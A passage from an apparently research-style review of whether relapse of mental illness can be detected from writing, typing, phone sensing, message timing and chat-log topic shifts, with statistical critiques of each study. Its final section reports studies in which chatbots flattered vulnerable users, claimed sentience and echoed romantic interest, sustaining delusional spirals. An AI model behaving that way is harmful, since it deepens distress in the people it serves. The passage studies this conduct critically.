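Two clinicians also read the messages from the last ten days. They found quarrels with friends and family that the topic software largely missed, partly because it analyzed each entry separately. If someone types "I went to school" and then "I hated it", the software detects a neutral entry about school and a negative entry with no topic. A current language model would probably do better if given both entries together, but it would need the original messages.

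Before the hospital stays, the app had typing data for 96% of days on average, but the adolescents had answered the project's questionnaires on only 33%. A system that depends on check-ins is likely to get fewer answers from people when they get worse, as with the missing mood scores in bipolar disorder.

In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) built a relapse detector using Facebook posts. They obtained 52,815 posts from 51 young people with a recent psychotic illness, along with the dates of their hospital stays. They treated the month before each stay as a relapse and all other months as relative health. In the relapse months, patients swore about twice as often (0.34% of words, compared with 0.17%) and used fewer words about work, friends and health.

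The detector learned what healthy months look like and flagged any month that did not fit. It caught 71% of relapse months, which the paper reports as "specificity" because it treats health as the positive result. But it also flagged 62% of healthy months. In total, it flagged 80 of the 121 test months, and 35 of those were relapse months.

That is hardly better than flagging months at random. Randomly flagging 62% of all months would catch about 62% of the relapses, and in a test this small, a nine-point difference could easily be luck. Relapses were also much more common in the test than in the patients' lives. Their full data covered 719 healthy months and 49 relapse months. At that ratio, about 7% of the months the detector flagged would be relapse months.

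Birnbaum and colleagues point out that some of the false alarms may have been correct. They found medical records for 20 of the 45 healthy months the detector flagged, and 18 of those records mentioned psychotic symptoms that had not led to a hospital stay. This would be strong evidence if symptoms were rare in the months the detector did not flag, but the researchers checked records only for the false alarms.

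The detector also learned from all the patients' healthy months together, so it compared each month with what was usual for the group. Separate baselines for each patient might have worked better, although many patients wrote too little to build one.

### Moments of change on Reddit

CLPsych, a workshop on language and clinical psychology, runs a regular competition in which teams analyze the same set of posts. In 2022, teams had to find changes in mood in a user's timeline and estimate suicide risk. Later editions added harder tasks, such as marking the evidence in a post and summarizing how a person's state developed. The tasks and data have changed, so scores from different years are not comparable.

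*CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry. The organizers supplied Reddit timelines from 30 users for training and 10 for testing. One task was to find "moments of change", which are either switches, where someone's well-being changes suddenly, or escalations, where a mood gradually intensifies.

The team had several language models describe the mental state in each post, then trained a separate classifier on those descriptions. The classifier came fourth with an F1 score of 0.572. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real changes caught, and a perfect system would score 1. The organizers' best baseline, a network designed for sequences of posts, also scored 0.572. A small language model given only instructions scored 0.272.

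Switches were harder to find than escalations, which is a problem for detecting mania because it can start within days. The team's classifier for escalations could also use later posts, which a live system would not have. The correct answers were labels on the posts themselves, so a change that did not show in someone's writing would not count as a miss. With ten test users, a few people whose posts were hard to classify could change the ranking.

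Another task in the same competition, directly relevant to assistant memory, required teams to describe how a user's state changed over a series of posts. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues had the same model do this once from the posts and once from its own short summary of each post. The model did worse on all four measures of quality when it used the summaries. Agreement with the expert description fell from 0.797 to 0.722, and contradictions rose from 0.696 to 0.808. Even a much smaller model did better from the posts than the larger model did from summaries.

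The team's explanation is that summarizing each post discards the fine detail needed to describe changes between posts. The result comes from one team using one prompt, and a model told to record mood and style might have lost less. Still, this study comes closest of these to testing written summaries. Condensing each post into prose made the description of change worse, whereas in the PTSD study, averaging numbers over many days sometimes improved the predictions.

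When the team added predicted labels for the mental state in each post and kept the original text, agreement rose to 0.818 and contradictions fell to 0.621. This supports storing dated mood ratings, as long as the provider keeps the conversations too.

### How much text a style measure needs

Birnbaum and colleagues call the amount of text needed for a reliable prediction an important open question. Simple arithmetic gives a lower limit. If a word makes up a share p of someone's writing, the typical error in measuring that share from n words is

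√(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the Talkspace data, clients' messages averaged 81 words, about 8 of which were "I", "me" or "my", so p is about 10%. For a single message, the typical error is 3.3 percentage points, which makes the measurement almost useless. The error falls to about 0.9 points with 1,000 words and 0.3 points with 10,000.

The nurse normally sends about 70 messages a week, or roughly 800 words. If 10% of her words are "I", "me" or "my", her weekly figure would vary by about one percentage point through chance alone. Software could detect a rise from 10% to 15% using one week of messages, but it would need many weeks to detect a rise to 11%, and the episode could be over by then.

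Detecting a change in how often someone uses rare words takes far more text. If one person's swearing doubled from 0.17% to 0.34% of their words, software would need about 6,800 words from each month to have even a 50% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level. Patients in the Facebook study averaged 35 posts in a relapse month, so each post would have to be nearly 200 words long. The researchers could detect the difference across 51 patients, but a detector has to work with one person's posts.

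These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if words occurred independently. Someone who swears once in an angry message is likely to swear again in it, so the real error is larger, particularly for emotion words. The effect is smaller for function words.

The amount of text can also change with the illness. Patients in the Facebook study wrote about half as many posts in relapse months as in healthy ones, so the detector had less text to work with in the months it was meant to detect. Mania may instead increase the amount of text. In her manic week the nurse sends 420 messages of twice the usual length, or about 9,000 words, which is plenty for measuring her style, but by then a simple count of her messages would have shown the change.

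### Changes of topic and genre

A person's style also changes with the task. On the same calm evening, the nurse might ask for verb practice in fragments, describe her holiday in Seville in the past tense and write a job application in full paragraphs. Linguistic distance would be low in "I need ten minutes of verb practice" and high in the holiday description. It would be undefined for a message without pronouns or verbs, such as "Spanish for ward sister?" Abdou and colleagues had to exclude 7% of therapy messages because they had no verbs and 9% because they had no pronouns, and those shares could well be higher in requests to an assistant.

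*When Psychological Change Becomes Textually Latent* (Mateeg, 2026) compared one person's casual chats with their therapeutic dialogues. Standard emotion software detected modest changes over time in the chats, but none in the dialogues after adjustment for message length, even though the person reported a profound change during that period. Evidence from one person is very thin, but the warning about length is sensible. If the nurse begins to write longer messages, many of her style measures will change even if her mood does not.

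One remedy is to compare only writing of the same kind, as with the separate baselines for night shifts. Software could compare this week's Spanish practice with earlier Spanish practice and leave out the job application. But each comparison then uses less text. If a quarter of the nurse's 800 words come from Spanish practice, the typical error in her pronoun rate doubles from about one percentage point to about two.

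In most of these studies, people were writing about their lives. The diarists were answering questions about their symptoms, the Talkspace clients had come to discuss their problems, and the Facebook users were posting for friends. Nearly all the participants were patients, or volunteers with a history of serious distress, and they had agreed to share their writing. No study followed people writing to an assistant for help with everyday tasks. The phone study comes closest, because its app recorded web searches and notes as well as messages to friends.

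Measures based on emotion words would probably work less well on everyday requests, because a request for a spreadsheet formula contains less emotion than a diary entry. But someone who asks for the same kind of help every week produces a more regular series than someone who posts on Facebook when there is news. If the nurse's requests for verb practice have looked alike for a year, a change in their wording could be easier to detect than a change in her diary.

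## Studies that track timing, typing and phone use

The nurse could word her requests for verb practice the same way for a year while the time she usually sent them moved from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. Timestamps would show that change without any analysis of what she wrote. Researchers have studied such signals mainly through passive sensing, in which an app records behavior without asking the user anything. A phone can log movement, location, calls, texts, screen use and typing speed, and software can combine several of these to estimate sleep.

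### A year of phone data in bipolar disorder

The best recent evidence comes from BipoSense, a study in Dresden that followed about 30 people with bipolar disorder for a year. Every two weeks, a psychologist interviewed them and recorded whether they had been well, depressed, manic or hypomanic on each day. Precise dates matter because a warning three days before an episode means little if the recorded start could be wrong by a week.

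Langner, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes*, averaged each signal over 14 days. During mania and hypomania, people were more active, communicated more, used their phones more and slept less than when they were well. During depression, they were less active, communicated less and slept less. The sleep figures came from a daily diary, not from the phone. Timing and activity therefore carry information about mental state, and they changed in the direction a psychiatrist would expect.

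Using phone data to warn of an episode is harder. *Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues) applied control charts to the same project's phone data. The charts did not reliably detect episodes or the two weeks before them, and patients' own mood ratings detected current episodes better.

Guth and colleagues then tried measures closer to the symptoms, namely how many places a person visited each day, how often they moved between them and how long they typically stayed. They charted these measures for 28 people, with limits set for each person, and checked the charts against 46 episodes. Their target was to catch at least half of the episodes while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of healthy days. No measure met this target, even though the researchers tuned the charts on the same data, which normally inflates results. After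 they corrected for the number of tests, only the time spent at each place was still linked to episodes, and only after an episode had begun.

Gaps in the data may be part of the problem. The app recorded a new location only when the phone moved, so Guth and colleagues filled each gap with the last known place. This rule produced about 87% of the final data points. Assuming the person hasn't moved is reasonable if they are asleep at home, but a dead battery would produce the same record.

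Phone use may give more warning of depression than of mania. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that Ludwig's group found changes in outgoing calls, screen time and phone inactivity in the one or two weeks before depressive episodes. Before manic episodes, only missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls changed, and even these effects were inconsistent. This suggests that the nurse's manic week could begin with little warning.

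### Unusual days before a psychotic relapse

Research on schizophrenia has focused on anomalies, meaning days that differ sharply from the usual. In *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia through digital phenotyping* (2018), Barnett, Torous and colleagues used phones to track the movement and social contact of 17 patients for up to three months. Anomalies were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times.

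CrossCheck, a larger project in New York, gave patients an Android phone for a year. Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data*, analyzed 60 of them, of whom 18 relapsed, some more than once. They worked as follows:

1. Software turned each hour into a row of numbers, such as minutes of screen use, texts sent and distance traveled.
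2. The researchers labeled the 30 days before each relapse as "near relapse" and all other days as healthy.
3. They trained a small neural network on healthy days to compress each row and then reconstruct it. A network trained this way reproduces ordinary hours well, so a large error points to an unusual hour.
4. They turned the errors for each hour into a single score and averaged the scores over the day.
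5. They marked a day as anomalous if its score exceeded a threshold chosen for that patient.
6. They compared the share of anomalous days near a relapse with the share on healthy days.

The score in step 4 extends the z-score to many measures at once:

s = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Here e is the list of errors for one hour, μ is the average error on healthy days, and Σ records how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. If screen use and texting usually rise together, an hour when both are high adds less to the score than it would if they were unrelated.

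In the typical patient, the software marked 25% of near-relapse days and 12% of healthy days as anomalous, so anomalies were about twice as common before a relapse. But patients varied widely, and for at least a quarter of them, the software marked 86% or more of their healthy days.

The network was trained on many patients together, and only the threshold was set for each patient. The researchers chose each threshold using some of the patient's near-relapse days and tested it on other near-relapse days. Fourteen of the 18 patients relapsed only once, so for them the researchers used half of the days before that relapse to set the threshold and the other half to test whether it predicted the same relapse, which would be impossible for a patient whose relapse had not yet happened.

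For four patients who relapsed more than once, Adler and colleagues compared the sensor data with clinical notes. They present the notes as support for the method, but some of the details conflict. One man's phone data showed longer sleep before all three relapses, but according to the notes for two of them, he had difficulty sleeping or was barely sleeping. Another patient's phone detected more conversations before each relapse, although by the second she had mostly stopped speaking. His phone may have been lying unused while he was awake, and hers may have picked up other people's voices. Comparing data with a personal baseline can correctly show that something has changed but give the wrong idea of what changed.

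### Twice as many anomalies, and still a poor alarm

Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, tested a stricter system in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. The study followed 76 patients and 56 healthy people for an average of 156 days. Twenty patients relapsed, three of them twice. The software compared each day of a person's data with that person's neighboring days and flagged the day only if the probability of a result that unusual occurring by chance was 0.5% or less.

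Again, anomalies were about twice as common in the month before a relapse. But only 13 of the 188 anomalies came in such a month, so at least 10 of the 23 relapses had no warning. The other 175 anomalies were false alarms. That is only about three per person per year, but clinicians would soon stop paying attention to an alarm that is wrong 93% of the time.

The two systems differ enormously in how often they raise an alarm, yet about the same share of their alarms is correct.

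| | Adler and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged in the month before a relapse | 25% | 0.62% |
| Share flagged at other times | 12% | 0.29% |
| Ratio | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Share of all data from the month before a relapse | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 7% | 7% |

The 7% for Adler and colleagues is calculated from their other figures. The calculation assumes that the software would flag patients who never relapsed as often as it flagged the other patients when they were well.

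As with the million weekly users, the reason is that the event the software is meant to detect is rare. Anomalies are twice as common before a relapse, so an anomaly roughly doubles the chance that a given day precedes a relapse, but only from 3.6% to 7%. For half of the alarms to be correct, anomalies would have to be about 27 times as common before a relapse as at other times.

Counting anomalies over a longer period should help, but a full month's count would come too late to warn of a relapse. At the rates Adler and colleagues found, a stable month would have between three and four anomalous days and the month before a relapse would have seven or eight. That difference would be about two standard deviations if the days were independent, but unusual days tend to come in runs, which makes monthly counts more variable.

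*Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021) reports the most impressive figures in this field, with 89% sensitivity, 75% specificity and a positive predictive value of 60%. The study looked for days on which two kinds of behavior, such as sleep and movement, were unusual at once, but it calculated these figures per person, not per day. Of 90 participants, 39 had at least one such day, and about 23 of those relapsed. About 26 of the 90 relapsed in total, so picking people at random would have been right 29% of the time, which makes prediction far easier than a rate of 3.6% would. Nobody in the study was hospitalized, and most of the relapses were milder than a hospital stay.

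Eleven of the 39 people with a double anomaly were healthy volunteers. Henson and colleagues think one reason is that many of the volunteers were students with irregular timetables. An assistant could face the same problem, since many of its users are students.

Recent reviews are cautious too. *Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health* (Dormechele, Addo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found mixed results for wearables and predictive algorithms, but better results for text-message programs and therapy apps. Those programs and apps support people, so their success doesn't show that software can predict a relapse. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, another 2026 review, describes the methods of phone-based monitoring as still at a very early stage.

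### Typing rhythm and web searches

Typing is closer to what people do with an assistant. In *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata* (Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues, 2018), people with bipolar disorder spent eight weeks using BiAffect, a phone keyboard that recorded when they pressed keys and how the phone moved. The review *Digital Phenotyping in Bipolar Disorder* lists 19 participants. The researchers compared the keyboard records with clinicians' ratings of mood. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, frequent autocorrection was associated with depression and frequent backspacing with mania.

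*Tapping into truth* (2025) summarizes three later studies of typing speed, which had conflicting results. Zulueta and colleagues found slower typing with more severe depression. A second team found the same when it followed individuals over time, but found no link when it compared different people. A third found faster typing in more depressed adolescents, though the link was weak and disappeared after correction for multiple tests. The second result reverses the usual pattern in studies of writing, where differences between people were easier to detect than changes within a person. If it holds up, a personal baseline is essential for interpreting typing speed.

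An assistant normally receives a message only when the user sends it, so its transcripts contain no backspaces or pauses between keys. A provider could log every keypress in its own text box, but that would be a new kind of data collection and would raise its own legal questions. The times at which people type may be useful even without keystroke details. *Keying Into Cognition* (2026) extracted daily routines and sleep patterns from typing alone, and these improved its estimates of how quickly people with mood disorders process information. However, a keyboard records typing in every app on a phone, while an assistant has only the messages people send to it.

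Web searches resemble requests to an assistant more than diaries or Facebook posts do, because people usually search when they want something. Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process*, studied the search histories of young people with early psychosis. The review *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* reports that they analyzed 32,733 timestamped searches from 42 patients and 74 healthy volunteers. The relapse classifier had an AUC of 0.71, a real but weak signal. Given one relapse period and one healthy period, it would give the relapse period the higher risk score 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The patients also made fewer and shorter searches than the volunteers, but this difference between people can't show what changes before a relapse.

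In a much larger study, *Seeking Insights About Cycling Mood Disorders via Anonymized Search Logs*, Yom-Tov, White and Horvitz (2014) examined six months of Bing queries from 20,046 people with a strong interest in mood-stabilizing drugs. On days when these people searched for the drugs, their access to nutrition information, commercial information and adult material more than doubled. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, found this pattern in ordinary logs without installing an app on anyone's phone. But they could not confirm from the logs who had a mood disorder or whether anyone was ill on the days in question. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health* (2025), studies that link individuals' searches to clinical records are still rare.

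### Message times as a measure of sleep

Sleep is probably the most useful thing an assistant could infer from message times. *Agreement between smartphone-based mobile sensing and actigraphy sleep metrics in young people* (2026) calls disrupted sleep one of the most robust early signs of both manic and depressive episodes. It found that sleep estimates from phones came fairly close to those from wrist-worn sensors in young people with bipolar disorder. Phones were part of the participants' bedtime routines, which helps make such estimates accurate. Henson and colleagues warn that software may mistake a phone left on a table for a sleeping person.

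Message times are a cruder measure. They show when someone was awake, but the gap between two messages is only an upper limit on how long the person slept. If the nurse writes at 1:40 a.m. and next at 3 p.m., she may have slept for twelve hours or not at all. If she writes until 5:10 a.m. and starts again at 7:30, she slept for at most two hours and twenty minutes in between. She might have napped that afternoon, but a week of such nights would be strong evidence of too little sleep.

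This makes message times better suited to detecting mania than depression. Messages sent all night show that a manic user is sleeping little, but when a depressed user stays in bed until noon, the gap in messages could also be a morning at work. Message times also miss a manic user's short sleep if the user spends the night at parties or writes to someone other than the assistant.

### When the user stops writing

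A chat service receives no data while its user is silent, though the silence may itself be a warning sign. Phone inactivity was among the signals that changed before depressive episodes in the Dresden data, and the young patients in the earlier Facebook study posted about half as often before a relapse.

Before analyzing phone data, researchers have to decide how to interpret hours with no recorded activity. In the CrossCheck data, the typical patient's phone recorded nothing for about a quarter of all hours. If some sensors were working but the phone recorded no texts, Adler and colleagues entered zero texts. If no sensor recorded anything, they entered average values for that hour of the day, or the last known location, and added a marker for the missing data.

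The researchers filled missing hours with average values so that the network would detect anomalies in real behavior instead of in gaps. They acknowledge that a patient who stops using the phone may be withdrawing from other people. Anomalous days had fewer missing hours than other days, but the method partly guarantees that result, because an hour filled with average values looks normal. The result is therefore weak evidence that gaps don't matter.

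Cohen and colleagues instead treated data quality, the share of expected data that arrived, as a signal in its own right. Over the whole study, patients who relapsed supplied slightly more of the expected sensor data than patients who did not (59% compared with 56%). These figures compare different people, so they don't show whether a patient's phone sent less data just before a relapse.

A baseline can include silence if it records the usual pattern of gaps. Suppose the nurse writes on six days out of seven and her brother on one day in three. If days were independent, the chance of silence on any given five days in a row would be about 1 in 17,000 for her and 13% for him. Real days are not independent, and a five-day silence from her is far more likely than that figure implies. She may be on holiday, or she may have lost her phone, let her subscription lapse or moved to another assistant.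 A phone app can often distinguish a dead battery from a person who is lying still, but the assistant has no data beyond the gap itself.

The assistant can also do less when a user goes silent. If the nurse sends a strange message, the assistant can gently ask how she has been sleeping. But if she has stopped writing, the provider would have to contact her by notification or email, which is more intrusive and more awkward when the alarm is false.

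### Travel, holidays and shared accounts

A clock time is useful only with the right time zone. If the nurse visits a place six hours behind home, a message she sends at 9 p.m. will be 3 a.m. in her home time zone, and a week of evening messages could look like a week without sleep. According to *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates and Their Associations With Symptoms*, the BiAffect keyboard avoids this by storing universal time together with the user's time zone. A chat service can do the same, but it may get the zone wrong if she connects through a server in another country. Even correct local times will look odd for a few days while she gets over jet lag.

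Holidays, like night shifts, need their own baseline. December is unusual for many people, so the best comparison may be with the previous December, but a new user has no data from that month. The pandemic was a more extreme case. Cohen and colleagues collected their data under restrictions that differed between Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal, and caution that phone behavior may not have been typical.

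Shared accounts are a greater problem for assistants than for phones, which usually have one owner. Suppose the nurse sends 70 messages in a week, 6% of them after midnight. Her brother borrows her account during a deadline week and sends 50 more, 27% of them after midnight. The account's late-night share rises to about 15%, the top of her usual range, although both are behaving normally. Software might be able to use writing style to help separate the two, but only if it has a record of how each one writes.

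### Patients who had agreed to monitoring

Participants in the clinical phone studies agreed to take part and knew what the app recorded. In CrossCheck, 129 of the people assessed did not want to join, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not give informed consent. Cohen and colleagues required participants with a psychotic illness to be in active treatment, and a research assistant met each participant every month. People who accept this much attention may differ from those who would refuse, and knowing about the app may also affect how they use their phones.

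In clinical monitoring, an alarm can reach someone who knows the patient. In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2025) interviewed people with psychosis about a planned system that would alert patients, their clinical team or both. *The ILIA study* is the plan for a randomized trial at eight German psychiatric hospitals. The trial compares ordinary care with treatment that includes 12 months of phone- and web-based monitoring. Such a trial can test whether alarms lead to better care, which studies of past data cannot do.

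The clinicians also supplied the dates of illness. In Dresden, the researchers knew when each episode began because a psychologist asked about it up to 26 times a year. An assistant's provider would usually have no such dates, so it couldn't calculate how many of the unusual weeks it flagged were false alarms.

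## What chat logs show about users' habits

The nurse can have a baseline only if she writes to her assistant often and in much the same way each week. Logs of real conversations can show how many people do that.

### How much regular users write

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Each person had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, and received a small payment for donating their data. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations and 825,672 exchanges (a message and its reply). The audit of 80 people's memory entries came from the same donation project.

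The average participant had used ChatGPT for 714 days, averaging four to five conversations, or about 27 messages, a week. Most people probably wrote less than that, because a few very heavy users raise the average. At 27 messages a week, software could easily detect a jump to 420, but not a modest change in timing. If someone usually sends 6% of their messages after midnight, chance alone would move that share by four to five percentage points from week to week.

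The average conversation lasted 16.6 hours from start to finish, and some lasted far longer, presumably because people return to old chats. A feature series should therefore use the date of each message, not the date the conversation began.

Users of WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, got free access to the models in return for sharing their chats. Of 2.6 million users, about 95% had a single conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. Only 837, or about one in 3,200, met the InVivoGPT standard of 100 conversations and 90 days.

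That figure surely understates how many people write enough for a baseline. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled internet address, so someone who writes from home and from work may count as two people. Many visitors also probably had another assistant for everyday use. Neither collection shows what share of ChatGPT's own users would qualify. But no method can produce a useful baseline for someone who opens an assistant only a few times a year.

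Even the regular users changed over the years. Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the conversations and found that people's topics became more varied. An index of topic diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from three equally common topics to between five and six. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%, and the share who disclosed personal information rose from 60–70% to over 90%.

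Some of this may reflect heavier use, since a person who has more conversations in a month has more chances to do any of these things at least once. The changes also sped up after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could talk aloud and more often suggested what to discuss next. A baseline from 2023 might therefore flag many of these people in 2025 because the product had changed.

### Steady users in a changing crowd

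An average can rise because people change or because new people arrive with different habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated these causes using logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 people between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so nearly all were new users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the population as a whole.

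Overall usage changed a lot in six months. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write a text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less. For example, their sentences became 6% to 10% longer, about a third of the change across all users. Most of the difference came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start.

When habits are stable, the nurse's weeks from last spring remain a fair baseline for this week, and the narrow spread makes smaller changes easier to notice. Comparing each user with the current average would mislead a provider if the population's habits shifted. A Copilot user whose share of lookups stayed at 62% would look typical in April but 13 points above average in September, while one who dropped from 62% to 49% would look typical in both months.

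Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge a gap in the evidence for stability. They averaged the changes across people, so the result would also have been close to zero if half the users had moved one way and half the other. They did not report how much each person varied from week to week, which a baseline needs.

Their results also differ from those of Karnam and colleagues in one respect. Copilot users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of the period, while the ChatGPT donors' topics became more varied. The studies cover different products and use different measures, but they also span different lengths of time, and habits may last for months but not years. If so, even a steady user's baseline would need to be updated periodically.

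How people ask seems to be steadier than what they ask for. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users and separated each request from the wording around it. For regular users, the totals after i conversations closely followed two formulas:

kinds of request ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.9

ways of asking ≈ ln(i + 0.77) + 0.45

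After 20 conversations, the typical user had made about 14 kinds of request but had used only three or four ways of asking. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Writing "please" is therefore a habit that tends to last, and if the retired teacher stopped doing it, that might be a better signal than a new topic.

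Even short messages can help identify who wrote them. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) took 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 WildChat users and trained software to identify who had written a new one. The software was right 64% of the time, although half the messages were under 100 characters. With only ten style measures, such as punctuation and sentence length, it was right 25% of the time, because people's style varied with the task. The 64% may partly reflect users' favorite subjects or templates they reuse, so it doesn't prove that a person's writing style is stable.

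Phrasing can also change for innocent reasons. Zhu and colleagues found that people tried out new wordings again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that they phrased requests for emotional support differently from other requests. A provider could check for the effect of a new model by looking at other long-standing users in the same weeks. If they all started to write differently on the day the model arrived, the nurse's new phrasing would mean little.

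A baseline should also leave out a user's first weeks. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day trial of a companion chatbot. People used it about as often at the end as at the beginning, but their opening accounts of what was troubling them became 3.4% shorter each day, or about 36% shorter over the two weeks. They also rated the chatbot as increasingly helpful, and had probably learned how little they needed to explain. Software that treated the first days as normal might wrongly flag these people as withdrawing.

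Familiarity can also make people more open. In *Tailored to you*, participants felt closer to the chatbot and shared more information as the sessions went on. A user who starts sharing personal matters may therefore be growing more comfortable with the assistant rather than becoming distressed.

### Measuring a shift in topics

The hour of a message is one number, but a mix of topics is a set of shares, so comparing two weeks takes a different measure. First, a model labels each conversation with a topic. Software then counts the labels and turns them into weekly shares. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are:

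M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Here P is a topic's usual share, Q is its share this week, M is the average of the two, and Σ means summing over all topics. A topic with a share of zero in one mix adds nothing to that mix's sum. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no topics in common. Hicke and Tomlinson used this measure to compare Copilot's users with WildChat's, but it works equally well for comparing two periods in one person's life.

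Suppose half of the nurse's conversations are normally about Spanish, and this week most of them are about careers and business.

| Topic | Usual share | This week | Added to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50% | 20% | 0.048 |
| Cooking | 20% | 10% | 0.012 |
| Nursing | 20% | 10% | 0.012 |
| Careers and business | 10% | 60% | 0.143 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.215 |

How unusual a divergence of 0.215 is depends on how many conversations she has. Chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.03 from her usual mix if she has 20 conversations a week, and about 0.1 if she has five, which is close to the average for the ChatGPT donors. Her own history is a better guide than these estimates. If her last twelve weeks differed from her usual mix by 0.02 to 0.08, this week clearly stands out.

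This could be the nurse's manic week, when she planned a chain of language schools, or equally the week when she applied for a new job. Both subjects belong under careers and business, so the shares and the divergence would be the same. An exam can have a similar effect. If she spent 60% of her conversations revising for a nursing exam and cut back on Spanish and cooking, the divergence would be 0.14.

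Narrower topics would separate a job application from a new business, but they need more data. Hicke and Tomlinson used 30 subject areas. If someone's conversations were spread evenly over all 30, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.3 in a week of 20 conversations, which is more than the nurse's manic week produced with four topics.

As with her rotating shifts, an ordinary memory entry, such as "The user is applying for a job at another hospital", could explain the change. The divergence also misses changes that don't affect the mix of topics. If the nurse became manic and practiced verbs until dawn every night, that mix might hardly change.

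The topic labels can also be wrong. When Karnam and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgments of 50 conversations, 70% were correct. Consistent mistakes do limited harm because they affect the usual weeks and the new week alike. But if the provider switches to a different labeling model, every user's mix of topics may appear to change on the same day. To make the weeks comparable again, the provider would have to relabel the old conversations, which it can do only if it has kept the transcripts.

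### Nineteen people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. The researchers found the participants through a survey, a support group and journalists. They wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs, or a chatbot's flattery or claims to have feelings. A language model then applied the codes to every message.

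The paper found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and a claim or suggestion that the chatbot was sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. One person's log accounts for 31% of all the messages, so pooled figures like these mostly describe the heaviest users.

The researchers measured change mainly within conversations. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. Romantic messages may not be the cause of the longer conversations, because someone already attached to a chatbot would tend both to write them and to stay longer.

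Over longer periods, some users' topics changed completely. One person first asked for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and eventually began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. That change would probably have shown up in weekly topic shares. Moore and colleagues did not test whether people departed from their own earlier habits before things went wrong, but someone could do so with the eleven logs that were dated, which covered between 346 and 1,006 days.

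*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same 19 people, modeled how each delusional message makes further ones more likely and how that effect fades. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. Each side's effect on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve. The researchers conclude that users tend to cause sudden rises in delusional content and chatbots keep it going, although the order of messages can't prove causation.

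If they are right, a record of only the user's messages is incomplete. The nurse writes partly in response to the assistant, so a change in her writing could result from a change in the model.

Neither paper can show how well such codes would detect a developing delusion. Moore and colleagues studied only people who had already come to harm, and they excluded logs with no sign of delusions. All 19 people expressed friendship or romantic interest toward the chatbot, so an alarm for attachment would have flagged all of them. But the study can't show how often that alarm would also flag healthy people who are fond of a chatbot, because it includes none.

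The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the missing figure. Suppose 0.07% of users are in danger, as in the earlier example of a million users. If 1% of all other users express attachment, about one alarm in 15 would be correct. If 20% do, about one in 290 would be.

Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to classify conversations as delusional. The labels are also not accurate enough to rely on for individual messages. In a random sample, the model applied a code 49 times, and most human raters agreed in only 19 of those cases.

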